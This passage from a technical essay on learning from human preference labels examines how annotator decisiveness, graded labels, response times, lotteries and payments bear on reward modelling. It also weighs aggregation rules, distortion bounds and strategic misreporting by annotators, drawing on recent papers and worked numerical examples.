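The practical method therefore trains a network to predict q from features of the prompt, rather than estimating q separately for each prompt. It keeps the result between 0.5 and 2 and sets the geometric mean to 1. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the version with a learned q won 65.3% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, and the version with q fixed at 1 won 56.6%. A reward model judged these comparisons, and each version had only one training run.

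This suggests that giving prompts different scales is useful, but the paper doesn't claim to measure annotators' noise. It also proves that variation in response length alone can make the fitted scales differ between prompts. Dividing each response's implicit reward by its length removes this problem in the case the paper analyses. To compare annotators using margins, a developer would need a separate scale for each person and have to assume that "much better" means the same gap for everyone.

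### Graded labels and ties

Instead of choosing margins in advance, we can estimate where one grade ends and the next begins. In an ordinal model, an annotator perceives the utility gap g plus some noise, and her label depends on which of several intervals the result falls into. The boundaries between the intervals are called cut-points. If c₁ is the lowest perceived difference that she calls "slightly better" and c₂ the lowest that she calls "much better", then

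P(at least "slightly better") = σ(β[g − c₁]) and P("much better") = σ(β[g − c₂]).

The log-odds of these two probabilities differ by β(c₂ − c₁). If we know the cut-points, we can find β by dividing this difference by c₂ − c₁, even from repeated judgements of a single pair. The table uses cut-points of 0.5 and 2.5 to show how this separates a decisive annotator from one with a larger gap.

| Annotator | Picks a in a forced choice | Calls a at least "slightly better" | Calls a "much better" |
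|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 2.5, β = 1 | 92.4% | 88.1% | 50% |
| Gap 2.5, β = 2 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 50% |
| Gap 5, β = 1 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 92.4% |

The last two annotators make the same forced choices, but the one with the larger gap says "much better" far more often.

This only works if the annotators share the same cut-points. The second annotator's labels could also come from someone with a gap of 5, a β of 1 and cut-points of 1 and 5. He would care twice as much about the difference and be half as decisive, but would need differences twice as large before using the same words. If each annotator has personal cut-points, the labels no longer fix anyone's scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* notes a similar problem with prompts, where cut-points that vary freely between prompts can absorb any change in a prompt's noise scale.

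In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models with an ordinal model of this kind. They estimate one set of cut-points for everyone and fix the noise scale at 1, so the model has no separate β for each annotator. The fitted rewards can grow without limit, as with linearly separable choices, so the researchers add a penalty to keep the solution finite.

They contrast their approach with three existing ways of using graded labels, each of which relies on numbers that a developer picks by hand.

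- Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin of up to 3 from the reward gap, depending on the grade.
- HelpSteer2's developers multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3. An annotator who calls every preference strong then counts three times as much as one who calls every preference slight.
- A third approach treats each grade as a choice probability, for example 95% for "significantly better" and 65% for "negligibly better".

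The third approach comes closest to removing decisiveness. If an annotator always gives a pair the same grade, the best reward gap is the log-odds of the probability assigned to that grade, which is 2.9 for the top grade and 0.6 for the bottom one. The gap then depends on which grade's wording she chooses and no longer on how consistent she is.

Afsharrad and colleagues report that their models perform competitively with or better than these methods on several benchmarks. On held-out data, the predicted strength was within one grade of the annotator's label about 85% of the time. This is evidence that graded labels contain information a model can learn, though a prediction in the middle of the scale also counts as correct if the label is one grade higher or lower.

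*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* supports this more directly. For each HelpSteer3 comparison, it set aside one annotator's judgement and kept the case only if the others agreed on the better response. The annotator who was set aside agreed with the others 96.4% of the time when the others' average preference strength was low and 100% when it was high. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't show whether the stronger labels reflected larger gaps or larger gaps relative to the noise.

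Ties can be informative too. Suppose two responses are equally good, and two annotators each call a tie when they perceive a difference of less than 0.5 either way. An annotator with a β of 1 calls a tie 24% of the time, and one with a β of 4 calls a tie 76% of the time. In a forced choice, both would pick each response half of the time.

Developers often discard ties. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* removed them, which reduced its HelpSteer2 training data by 22% and its HelpSteer3 data by 6%. Keeping ties would help developers compare annotators, again on the assumption that everyone calls the same range of differences a tie.

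### When annotators use the scale differently

Two recent datasets illustrate the difficulty. The first, MENTAT, is a set of questions about psychiatric care presented in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025). For 57 questions about triage and documentation, where several answers can be reasonable, eight clinicians rated each of five possible answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

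These ratings contain much more than a ranking, but the researchers reduced them to comparisons. A rating of 90 against 10 therefore counts the same as 51 against 50, and equal ratings don't count at all. This avoids relying on each clinician's use of numbers, since some are strict and others accept more answers. The researchers then fitted

P_k(i over j) = σ(γ_k + α_k[u(i) − u(j)]),

where u is the shared score of an answer, α_k is a slope for each clinician and γ_k is an offset. The slope plays the same role as our β_k. It is meant to capture how strongly a clinician separates the answers.

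To make the model identifiable, Lamparth and colleagues require the scores for each question to sum to zero. This fixes the scores' level but not their scale. Ratios between slopes can still be identifiable, as with the judges who shared one utility function. But these clinicians often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8 across questions. A low slope could therefore reflect firm minority views.

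The offset is also hard to interpret. When it is negative, the probabilities of preferring i to j and j to i add up to less than 1, which would leave some probability for a tie. However, the comparisons don't include ties, so we can't use them to check how large that probability should be.

The second dataset, from *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), contains comparisons of AI-generated videos. Seven annotators cast 2,696 votes on 750 pairs and recorded how confident they were. The researchers used the confidence labels to avoid ties between videos, which would otherwise be common with fewer than four votes per pair on average.

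If annotators use confidence labels differently, weighting votes by confidence favours those who habitually report high confidence. Suppose four annotators split two against two, and a vote counts three times as much when the annotator is very confident. Someone who always claims to be very confident will win most of these splits, whether she has a strong preference, judges consistently or just likes that end of the scale.

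Asking each annotator to judge some pairs twice would help check the confidence labels. If one annotator repeats 95% of the choices she labels "very confident" and another repeats only 75%, the label doesn't correspond to the same choice log-odds for both. Even if the rates were equal, the label could still correspond to different utility gaps.

Inbasekar and colleagues report that annotators agreed with each other 66.9% of the time on average. Like the disagreement rates in early RLHF projects, this figure doesn't show whether the annotators were indecisive or had different tastes.

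### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, explains this by treating a decision as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. The running total starts at zero, drifts towards the better response at an average rate of v per second and fluctuates randomly along the way. The annotator chooses a when the total reaches B and chooses b when it reaches −B. If the fluctuations have a variance of 1 per second,

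choice log-odds = 2Bv and average decision time = (B/v) tanh(Bv).

A larger utility gap makes the drift faster, so choices are more consistent and decisions are quicker. The table shows this for one annotator with a fixed B.

| Choice log-odds | Probability of choosing a | Average time, compared with a toss-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33% |
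| 12 | over 99.99% | 17% |

Response times help most when choices provide little information. An annotator with log-odds of 6 and one with log-odds of 12 would both pick option a almost every time, but the second would take half as long if their values of B were equal. A single response time is weak evidence, however, because response times vary widely. For a toss-up, their standard deviation is about 82% of their average.

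In this model, response times also let us separate two sources of decisiveness. Suppose two annotators each choose option a 88% of the time, but one takes four seconds on average and the other takes one. Their log-odds are both 2, so Bv is 1 for both, and the average time is 0.76B². The slower annotator must therefore have twice the B and half the v, meaning that she waits for twice as much evidence before deciding and the evidence accumulates half as fast.

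We still can't say which annotator has the larger utility gap. The second annotator's evidence may accumulate faster because he cares more about the difference or because he is better at noticing it. The drift is the product of his utility gap and his sensitivity to it, and we can't separate these two factors, just as we couldn't separate β from the gap. The calculation also assumes that both annotators' evidence has the same random variation and that we can subtract their reading time, which may be most of the total time when responses are long.

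*ResponseRank* relies on a weaker assumption, that an annotator's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences than her slower ones. The method sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. If one annotator takes 20, 35 and 60 seconds on three comparisons and another takes twice as long on each, they produce the same ranking, so differences in overall pace between annotators have no effect.

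The loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. From the comparisons that remain, the model picks the next one with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward gap. A dummy item with a gap of zero comes last, which encourages the gaps to be positive. If two comparisons have gaps of 2 and 1, the ranking with the larger gap first has probability

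[e²/(e² + e + 1)] × [e/(e + 1)] = 0.49,

compared with 0.22 for the reverse order with the dummy item still last. With just one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can mix data with and without response times.

The step that removes differences in pace also removes differences in strength of feeling. An annotator who cares twice as much about everything would decide faster on every pair, but the order of her comparisons from fastest to slowest wouldn't change. The method can therefore improve estimates of which of an annotator's preference gaps are larger, but it can't compare the size of one annotator's gaps with another's.

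In simulations where annotators differed in pace, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance using 61% to 83% as much data. Shuffling the response times made it worse, so the times were helping. The paper measures how well a model learns preference strength by correlating the true sizes of utility gaps with the estimated ones. Multiplying all the estimates by ten leaves this correlation unchanged, so it tests the relative sizes of the gaps and not their overall scale.

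Response times from real annotators were much less useful, and the version that used them performed poorly on MultiPref, which has labels from 227 crowdworkers. The researchers suggest this may be because the workers also had to record the strength of their preferences and explain them, which lengthened the recorded times. Stated strength improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry model, a difference small enough to be chance. Agreement among the four annotators of each pair improved accuracy by 3 points, and the model then needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the Bradley-Terry result. But agreement describes the group, so it can't measure how decisive any one annotator is.

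### Lotteries

We can also learn about utility gaps by asking people to choose between gambles. Suppose an annotator prefers response a to b and b to c. We offer her a choice between receiving b for certain and a lottery that gives her a with probability p and c otherwise. If she cares about average utility, she is indifferent when

u(b) = p × u(a) + (1 − p) × u(c),

which we can rearrange as

[u(b) − u(c)]/[u(a) − u(c)] = p.

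If she is indifferent at p = 0.7, then b is 70% of the way from c to a. If her choices are noisy, we look for the value of p at which she picks the lottery half the time. Her decisiveness doesn't affect this point, because β multiplies a gap of zero there. We also don't need to know whether the noise is logistic or normal, as long as it favours neither option.

This avoids two problems with estimating the same ratio from ordinary choices: the answer depends on the assumed noise curve, and uneven attention can distort it. But we have to assume that the annotator weighs utilities by their probabilities. Someone who dislikes risk may turn down a lottery even when its average utility is higher than b's, which would make b look better than it is. Someone who treats a 1% chance as though it were 5% would also distort the estimate.

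A lottery doesn't help us compare how much different people care. Suppose a second annotator is also indifferent at p = 0.7 but cares ten times as much about every difference. Both sides of his equation are ten times as large, so the same p solves it. More generally, replacing u by cu + d, with c positive, leaves every indifference point unchanged.

His other choices don't reveal the scale either. As p rises above 0.7, the log-odds that he picks the lottery increase by β[u(a) − u(c)] for each unit of p. A steep increase could mean that he is very decisive or that the difference between a and c matters a great deal to him.

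Lotteries are also difficult to use in practice, because they should determine which response the annotator receives and uses. A worker labelling someone else's question doesn't need the answer, and so has no reason to care about the odds.

### Payments

With payments, we measure a utility gap by the amount of money that would make up for it. Suppose an annotator prefers a to b, and we offer her money to accept b instead. If each pound is worth m to her in utility, she is indifferent when the payment equals

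[u(a) − u(b)]/m.

As with lotteries, we look for the offer she accepts half the time, so β doesn't affect the result. We learn about β from her other answers, because each extra pound raises the log-odds that she accepts by βm.

If the payment is £2 for one annotator and £4 for another, the second annotator's utility gap may be twice as large, or a pound may be worth half as much to him. Both explanations can fit all their answers.

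Payments therefore provide a common unit if we assume a pound is worth the same to everyone. That may be reasonable for small sums and people with similar incomes, but it is much less so for annotators in countries with very different wages. To correct for income, we would need to know how the value of a pound changes with income, which we can't learn from these choices.

The money should also be real, because an annotator can name any amount without consequence if she knows nobody will pay it. Even with real payments, a worker who has no use for the response may accept a very small sum to take the worse one. Her answers would correctly show that the outcome matters little to her personally, but she may still be an excellent judge of which response would help the person who asked.

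## How much should a decisive annotator count?

How much a decisive annotator should count depends on why she is decisive and on what the developer wants from her. Suppose we scale every annotator's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and somehow learn each person's β in those units. Four annotators with a β of 1 prefer response a to response b, and a fifth with a β of 5 prefers b. These are the only two responses, so everyone's utility gap between them is 1.

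### Caring, discernment and habit

If β reflects how much each person cares, and the developer wants the largest total benefit, b should win by 5 to 4. We gave everyone's utilities the same range, so any difference in how much people care has to appear in β.

Suppose instead that one response really is better by a shared standard, and β reflects how well each annotator can tell. Each label is then a piece of evidence. An annotator picks the better response with probability σ(β), so her label multiplies the odds in favour of the response she picks by

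σ(β)/σ(−β) = e^β.

If the two responses were equally likely to be better before labeling and the annotators make independent errors, the four labels for a multiply the odds that a is better by e⁴, and the one label for b divides them by e⁵. The odds are then 2.7 to 1 that b is better.

The fifth annotator might also be consistent only because she always picks the longer response. Her β would then measure neither how much she cares nor how well she judges, so we should ignore it. If we count everyone equally, a wins by four votes to one.

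Caring and discernment both lead to weights proportional to β here, but they lead to different weights in other cases. Two pharmacists who learned from the same faulty textbook provide little more evidence than one, whereas two patients whom a bad answer would harm in the same way both count in full. A pharmacist with no stake in the answer can provide excellent evidence, although her interests add nothing to the total.

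Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about a fact or a community's views, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. Coyne doesn't discuss decisiveness, but the roles suggest different ways to treat it. A designer who wants annotators to extend her own judgement should favour those who agree with labels she has written herself. If she wants evidence about whether two drugs are safe together, she can weight annotators by discernment, but giving decisive people extra weight would bias an estimate of what a community thinks.

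On the authority model, annotators have a say because they form a random or representative sample of the population, so better judges don't get a larger say. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into dimensions and choosing the annotators' role in each. The same annotator could then have a different weight on medical accuracy than on political tone.

### Comparing how much people care

Adding up utilities assumes that we can compare how strongly different people feel. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish such a comparison. We can observe what a person chooses and what he would give up for it, but not whether he is more satisfied than someone else. His example was a story about a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the claim, but he saw no way to refute it scientifically.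 He thought politics should usually treat people as equals, but he regarded this as an ethical assumption.

Robbins doubted that we can compare utilities between people. Pairwise labels alone provably don't allow such comparisons, because we can rescale each annotator's utilities separately without changing any choice probability. But we often compare people's feelings in ordinary life, for example when we judge that one person's broken leg probably hurts more than another's stubbed toe.

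The economist John Harsanyi defended such comparisons in 1955. He argued that we make them by imagining ourselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing. If two people behave alike in every observable respect, he thought we had no good reason to assume a hidden difference in how much they feel. This lets us use evidence beyond the labels, such as whether an annotator takes warfarin. It helps less when people behave differently. If Ana's log-odds are 1 and Ben's are 3, Harsanyi's principle doesn't determine how much of the difference comes from how strongly each of them cares.

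Harsanyi also proved that if individuals and society both follow the standard rules for choosing under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities, but the theorem does not determine the weights.

### Equal ranges, equal variance or equal votes

A developer who can't compare how strongly different annotators feel could still try to give them an equal say. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens defended one way to do this in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), which is to rescale everyone's utilities to the same range before adding them up. They derived the rule from weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The rule doesn't require comparing feelings between people, but it still uses the relative sizes of the gaps between each person's own utilities, so an annotator who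 is nearly indifferent between two responses and hates a third can express that.

One of their conditions is that adding a redundant option must not change the ranking. An option is redundant if everyone regards it as equivalent to the same lottery over the existing options. The bad response e that reversed a ranking in an earlier example was not redundant, because one annotator thought it worse than all the existing options. The main objection to equal ranges is that they ignore differences in stakes. A person choosing between two fonts gets the same range as a patient choosing between safe and dangerous advice.

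William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued for equal variance instead in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020). The range depends only on an annotator's highest and lowest values. Suppose one annotator values a single response at 1 and 99 others at 0, while another values 50 at 1 and 50 at 0. Their ranges are equal, but the second values the two responses differently in about half of all pairs, and the first in only 2%. Variance is half the average squared difference in value between two randomly drawn responses, so equalising it makes that average the same for both annotators.

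It also gives the first annotator a gap of 10 between her favourite and the rest, compared with 2 for the second, so people with a single concern get a lot of influence over it. The choice of responses matters here too, since adding 50 paraphrases of her favourite would cut her gap from 10 to about 2.

The simplest rule is one person, one vote. When annotators choose between two responses, nobody can gain by voting against her own preference, and nobody's influence depends on an estimated scale. Coyne notes that majority rule is the default way to settle disagreements, and that many people think it gives the losers a reason to accept the result, particularly if they can win other votes. But a majority that hardly cares can outvote a minority with a lot to lose, and the same minority may lose every time. Coyne suggests that giving a minority group extra weight may be appropriate in such cases.

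Ordinary training on pooled labels doesn't follow this rule, because it gives hesitant annotators less influence. A developer would have to work out which response a hesitant annotator prefers before giving her a full vote.

### Why some annotators are more consistent

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who contradicted themselves in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the same annotator had rated two very similar exchanges with a chatbot in 683 cases, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, 17% of 281 pairs of ratings for prompts with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points.

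The researchers then examined 44 contradictions in PRISM that involved identical text. They concluded that the annotator had no real preference in 25 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. These classifications rely partly on their judgement of whether the text gave people anything to have a preference about. If the classifications are right, much of the inconsistency comes from people who had no preference to count, and it would be appropriate to give those labels a low weight.

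The inconsistent annotators also tended to be more lenient. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points, half the gap, although the paper's abstract describes the full 13 points as the effect of filtering. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency may not explain all of these changes, because removing the same number of annotators at random would also change some close verdicts.

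A developer who filters out inconsistent annotators may therefore also adopt a stricter standard of harm. The ratings don't show whether the consistent annotators cared more about harm or judged it better. Some may have rated nearly everything close to 100, which makes contradictions unlikely. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the final reward model.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate how attentive chatbot users are when they choose between two responses to their own questions. The two responses come from different language models, A and B. If careful users would prefer A's response a share μ of the time, user j picks it with probability

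1/2 + η_j(μ − 1/2),

where η_j is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for careful choice. This has the same form as the earlier model of mislabelling, with η = 2q − 1.

Attentiveness (η) and μ cannot be identified separately from these choices. A user who picks A 60% of the time could have an η of 1 if μ is 0.6, or an η of 0.2 if μ is 1. Cai and Li therefore assume in their main analysis that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen expert labels. This assumption can penalize people with unusual tastes. If μ is 0.98 but one careful user prefers A's responses only 60% of the time, the method estimates her η at about 0.2 and may discard her labels.

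The researchers tested the filter on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were coin tosses. Training only on the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the resulting language model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points in four settings. When both responses came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and the filter had no signal for identifying attentive users. The win rate stayed at 59%, although filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

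Neither study isolates how much people care. The simulated users all had the tastes of one reward model, and the real annotators' ratings depend on their judgement and how they use the scale, as well as how strongly they feel. How much people care may also be connected to how much attention they pay. One user may click at random because the difference hardly matters to her, and another because she is in a hurry, although it matters a great deal to her. The filter would treat them alike, but ignoring the second user could reduce total utility much more.

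### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a developer who wants to maximise average utility can fall short by training on pairwise labels. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a training method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited labels. A distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the best achievable average utility. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and every user follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same β.

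If each user makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

To see why, suppose β is 4.6, so that people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99% of the time. Response a is worth 1 to 18.7% of users, who value every other response at 0. The other 81.3% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Every pair then splits 50–50, so the labels don't distinguish a from the other responses. But a's average utility is 0.187, which is 2.3 times the average of 0.081 for each of the others.

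Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the lowest possible distortion. Instead of fitting a reward, it looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons. The proof uses the shape of the logistic curve. Let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, the curve's average slope between 0 and β. Its slope at zero is 1/4, and for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β[u − v]) − 1/2 ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv).

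Let u be a user's utility from NLHF's response and v her utility from the best policy's response. NLHF wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left side is at least zero on average. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times NLHF's, and 1/(4ℓ) equals the bound above.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
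|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Distortion rises with β because very consistent choices reveal little about the sizes of utility gaps. RLHF does worse when the policy must stay close to the starting model, since its distortion can then grow exponentially with β and can even be unbounded for some ways of pairing responses in the data. The KL limit may force the policy to choose between responses whose rewards fit badly because annotators rarely compared them directly.

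The shared β is a strong assumption. If one user is more consistent than another, the model can only represent the difference as larger utility gaps, which assumes that decisive people care more. Without a shared β, the guarantee fails. Suppose 99% of users value a at 1 and b at 0 but have a β of only 0.01, while the other 1% have the opposite values and a β of 4.6. Response b then gets 50.2% of the labels, and NLHF picks it every time. The average utility is 0.99 for a and 0.01 for b, a ratio of 99, while the guaranteed maximum was 2.34.

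Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the method to systems that know which groups a user belongs to and can vary their responses accordingly. Their version achieves the same bound for every group at once, even when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The highest distortion in any group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. They also assume a single β, and by averaging the ratings they assume that a point on the scale is worth the same to everyone.

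### Why annotators might exaggerate

If decisive annotators count for more, people have a reason to appear decisive. Someone who would honestly pick response a 60% of the time can pick it every time. That puts her five times as far from an even split, so she has five times as much influence on pooled labels. She could gain even more if the developer averages separately fitted rewards, because the fitted reward of a perfectly consistent annotator has no natural limit. Since she does prefer a, none of her labels would misstate which response she likes better.

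Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of strategic labelling with two annotators. Response a scores 1/2 on each of two features, while b scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. One annotator cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second, each with a weight of 1. If both answer honestly, a wins by 1 to 0.75. But if the first annotator answers as though she disliked the second feature, with weights of (1, −1), b wins by 0.75 to 0.5, and her utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

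In this example, she could get the same result by exaggerating her real preference. If she answers as though her weight on the first feature were 3, b wins by 2.25 to 2. Scaling everyone's weights to length 1 would cancel this exaggeration but not the false dislike, which would still make b win by 0.53 to 0.5.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, find that other normalisations are also open to manipulation. They study groups, such as hospitals in the same city, that share one language model and report their reward functions. Each group's rewards must be non-negative and either sum to 1 or have a maximum of 1. A group that prefers some responses to others and gives every response a reward above zero can always gain by misreporting, for example by lowering the reward it reports for its least favourite response.

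Suppose one group's true rewards for responses a and b are 1 and 0.6, and another's are 0.5 and 1. With λ = 0.25 and a starting model that gives each response half the time, honest reports lead to a policy that gives response a with probability 0.40. If the first group reports 1 and 0 instead, this probability rises to 0.88. The first group's expected reward rises from 0.76 to 0.95, while the second's falls from 0.80 to 0.56.

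Sun, Chen and colleagues solve the problem by charging each group for the loss that its report causes the others. Reporting honestly is then always a group's best strategy. But this requires that groups can pay and that we can measure their gains in money, so a rich group could outbid a poor one that cares more.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without payments or further assumptions, any method that never rewards lying achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total utility in the worst case, where k is the number of annotators. Their proof uses Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem about elections. If voters can never gain by lying, a deterministic election must either follow one fixed voter or limit the result to two fixed candidates.

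Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the policy can adjust each feature independently. Their method estimates each annotator's weights and takes the median weight for each feature. If three annotators have weights of 1, 2 and 5, raising the 5 to 50 leaves the median at 2. An annotator can still gain slightly by lying because the estimates contain errors, but the possible gain shrinks as each annotator provides more labels.

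The median also ignores strong preferences that are genuine. If 60% of annotators put a weight of 0.1 on a feature and 40% put a weight of −1 on it, the median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34. The policy would then favour a feature that lowers average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that their method approaches the best policy for average utility as annotators and labels increase, but that can't be true for this population, because its median and average stay on opposite sides of zero however many annotators the developer recruits.
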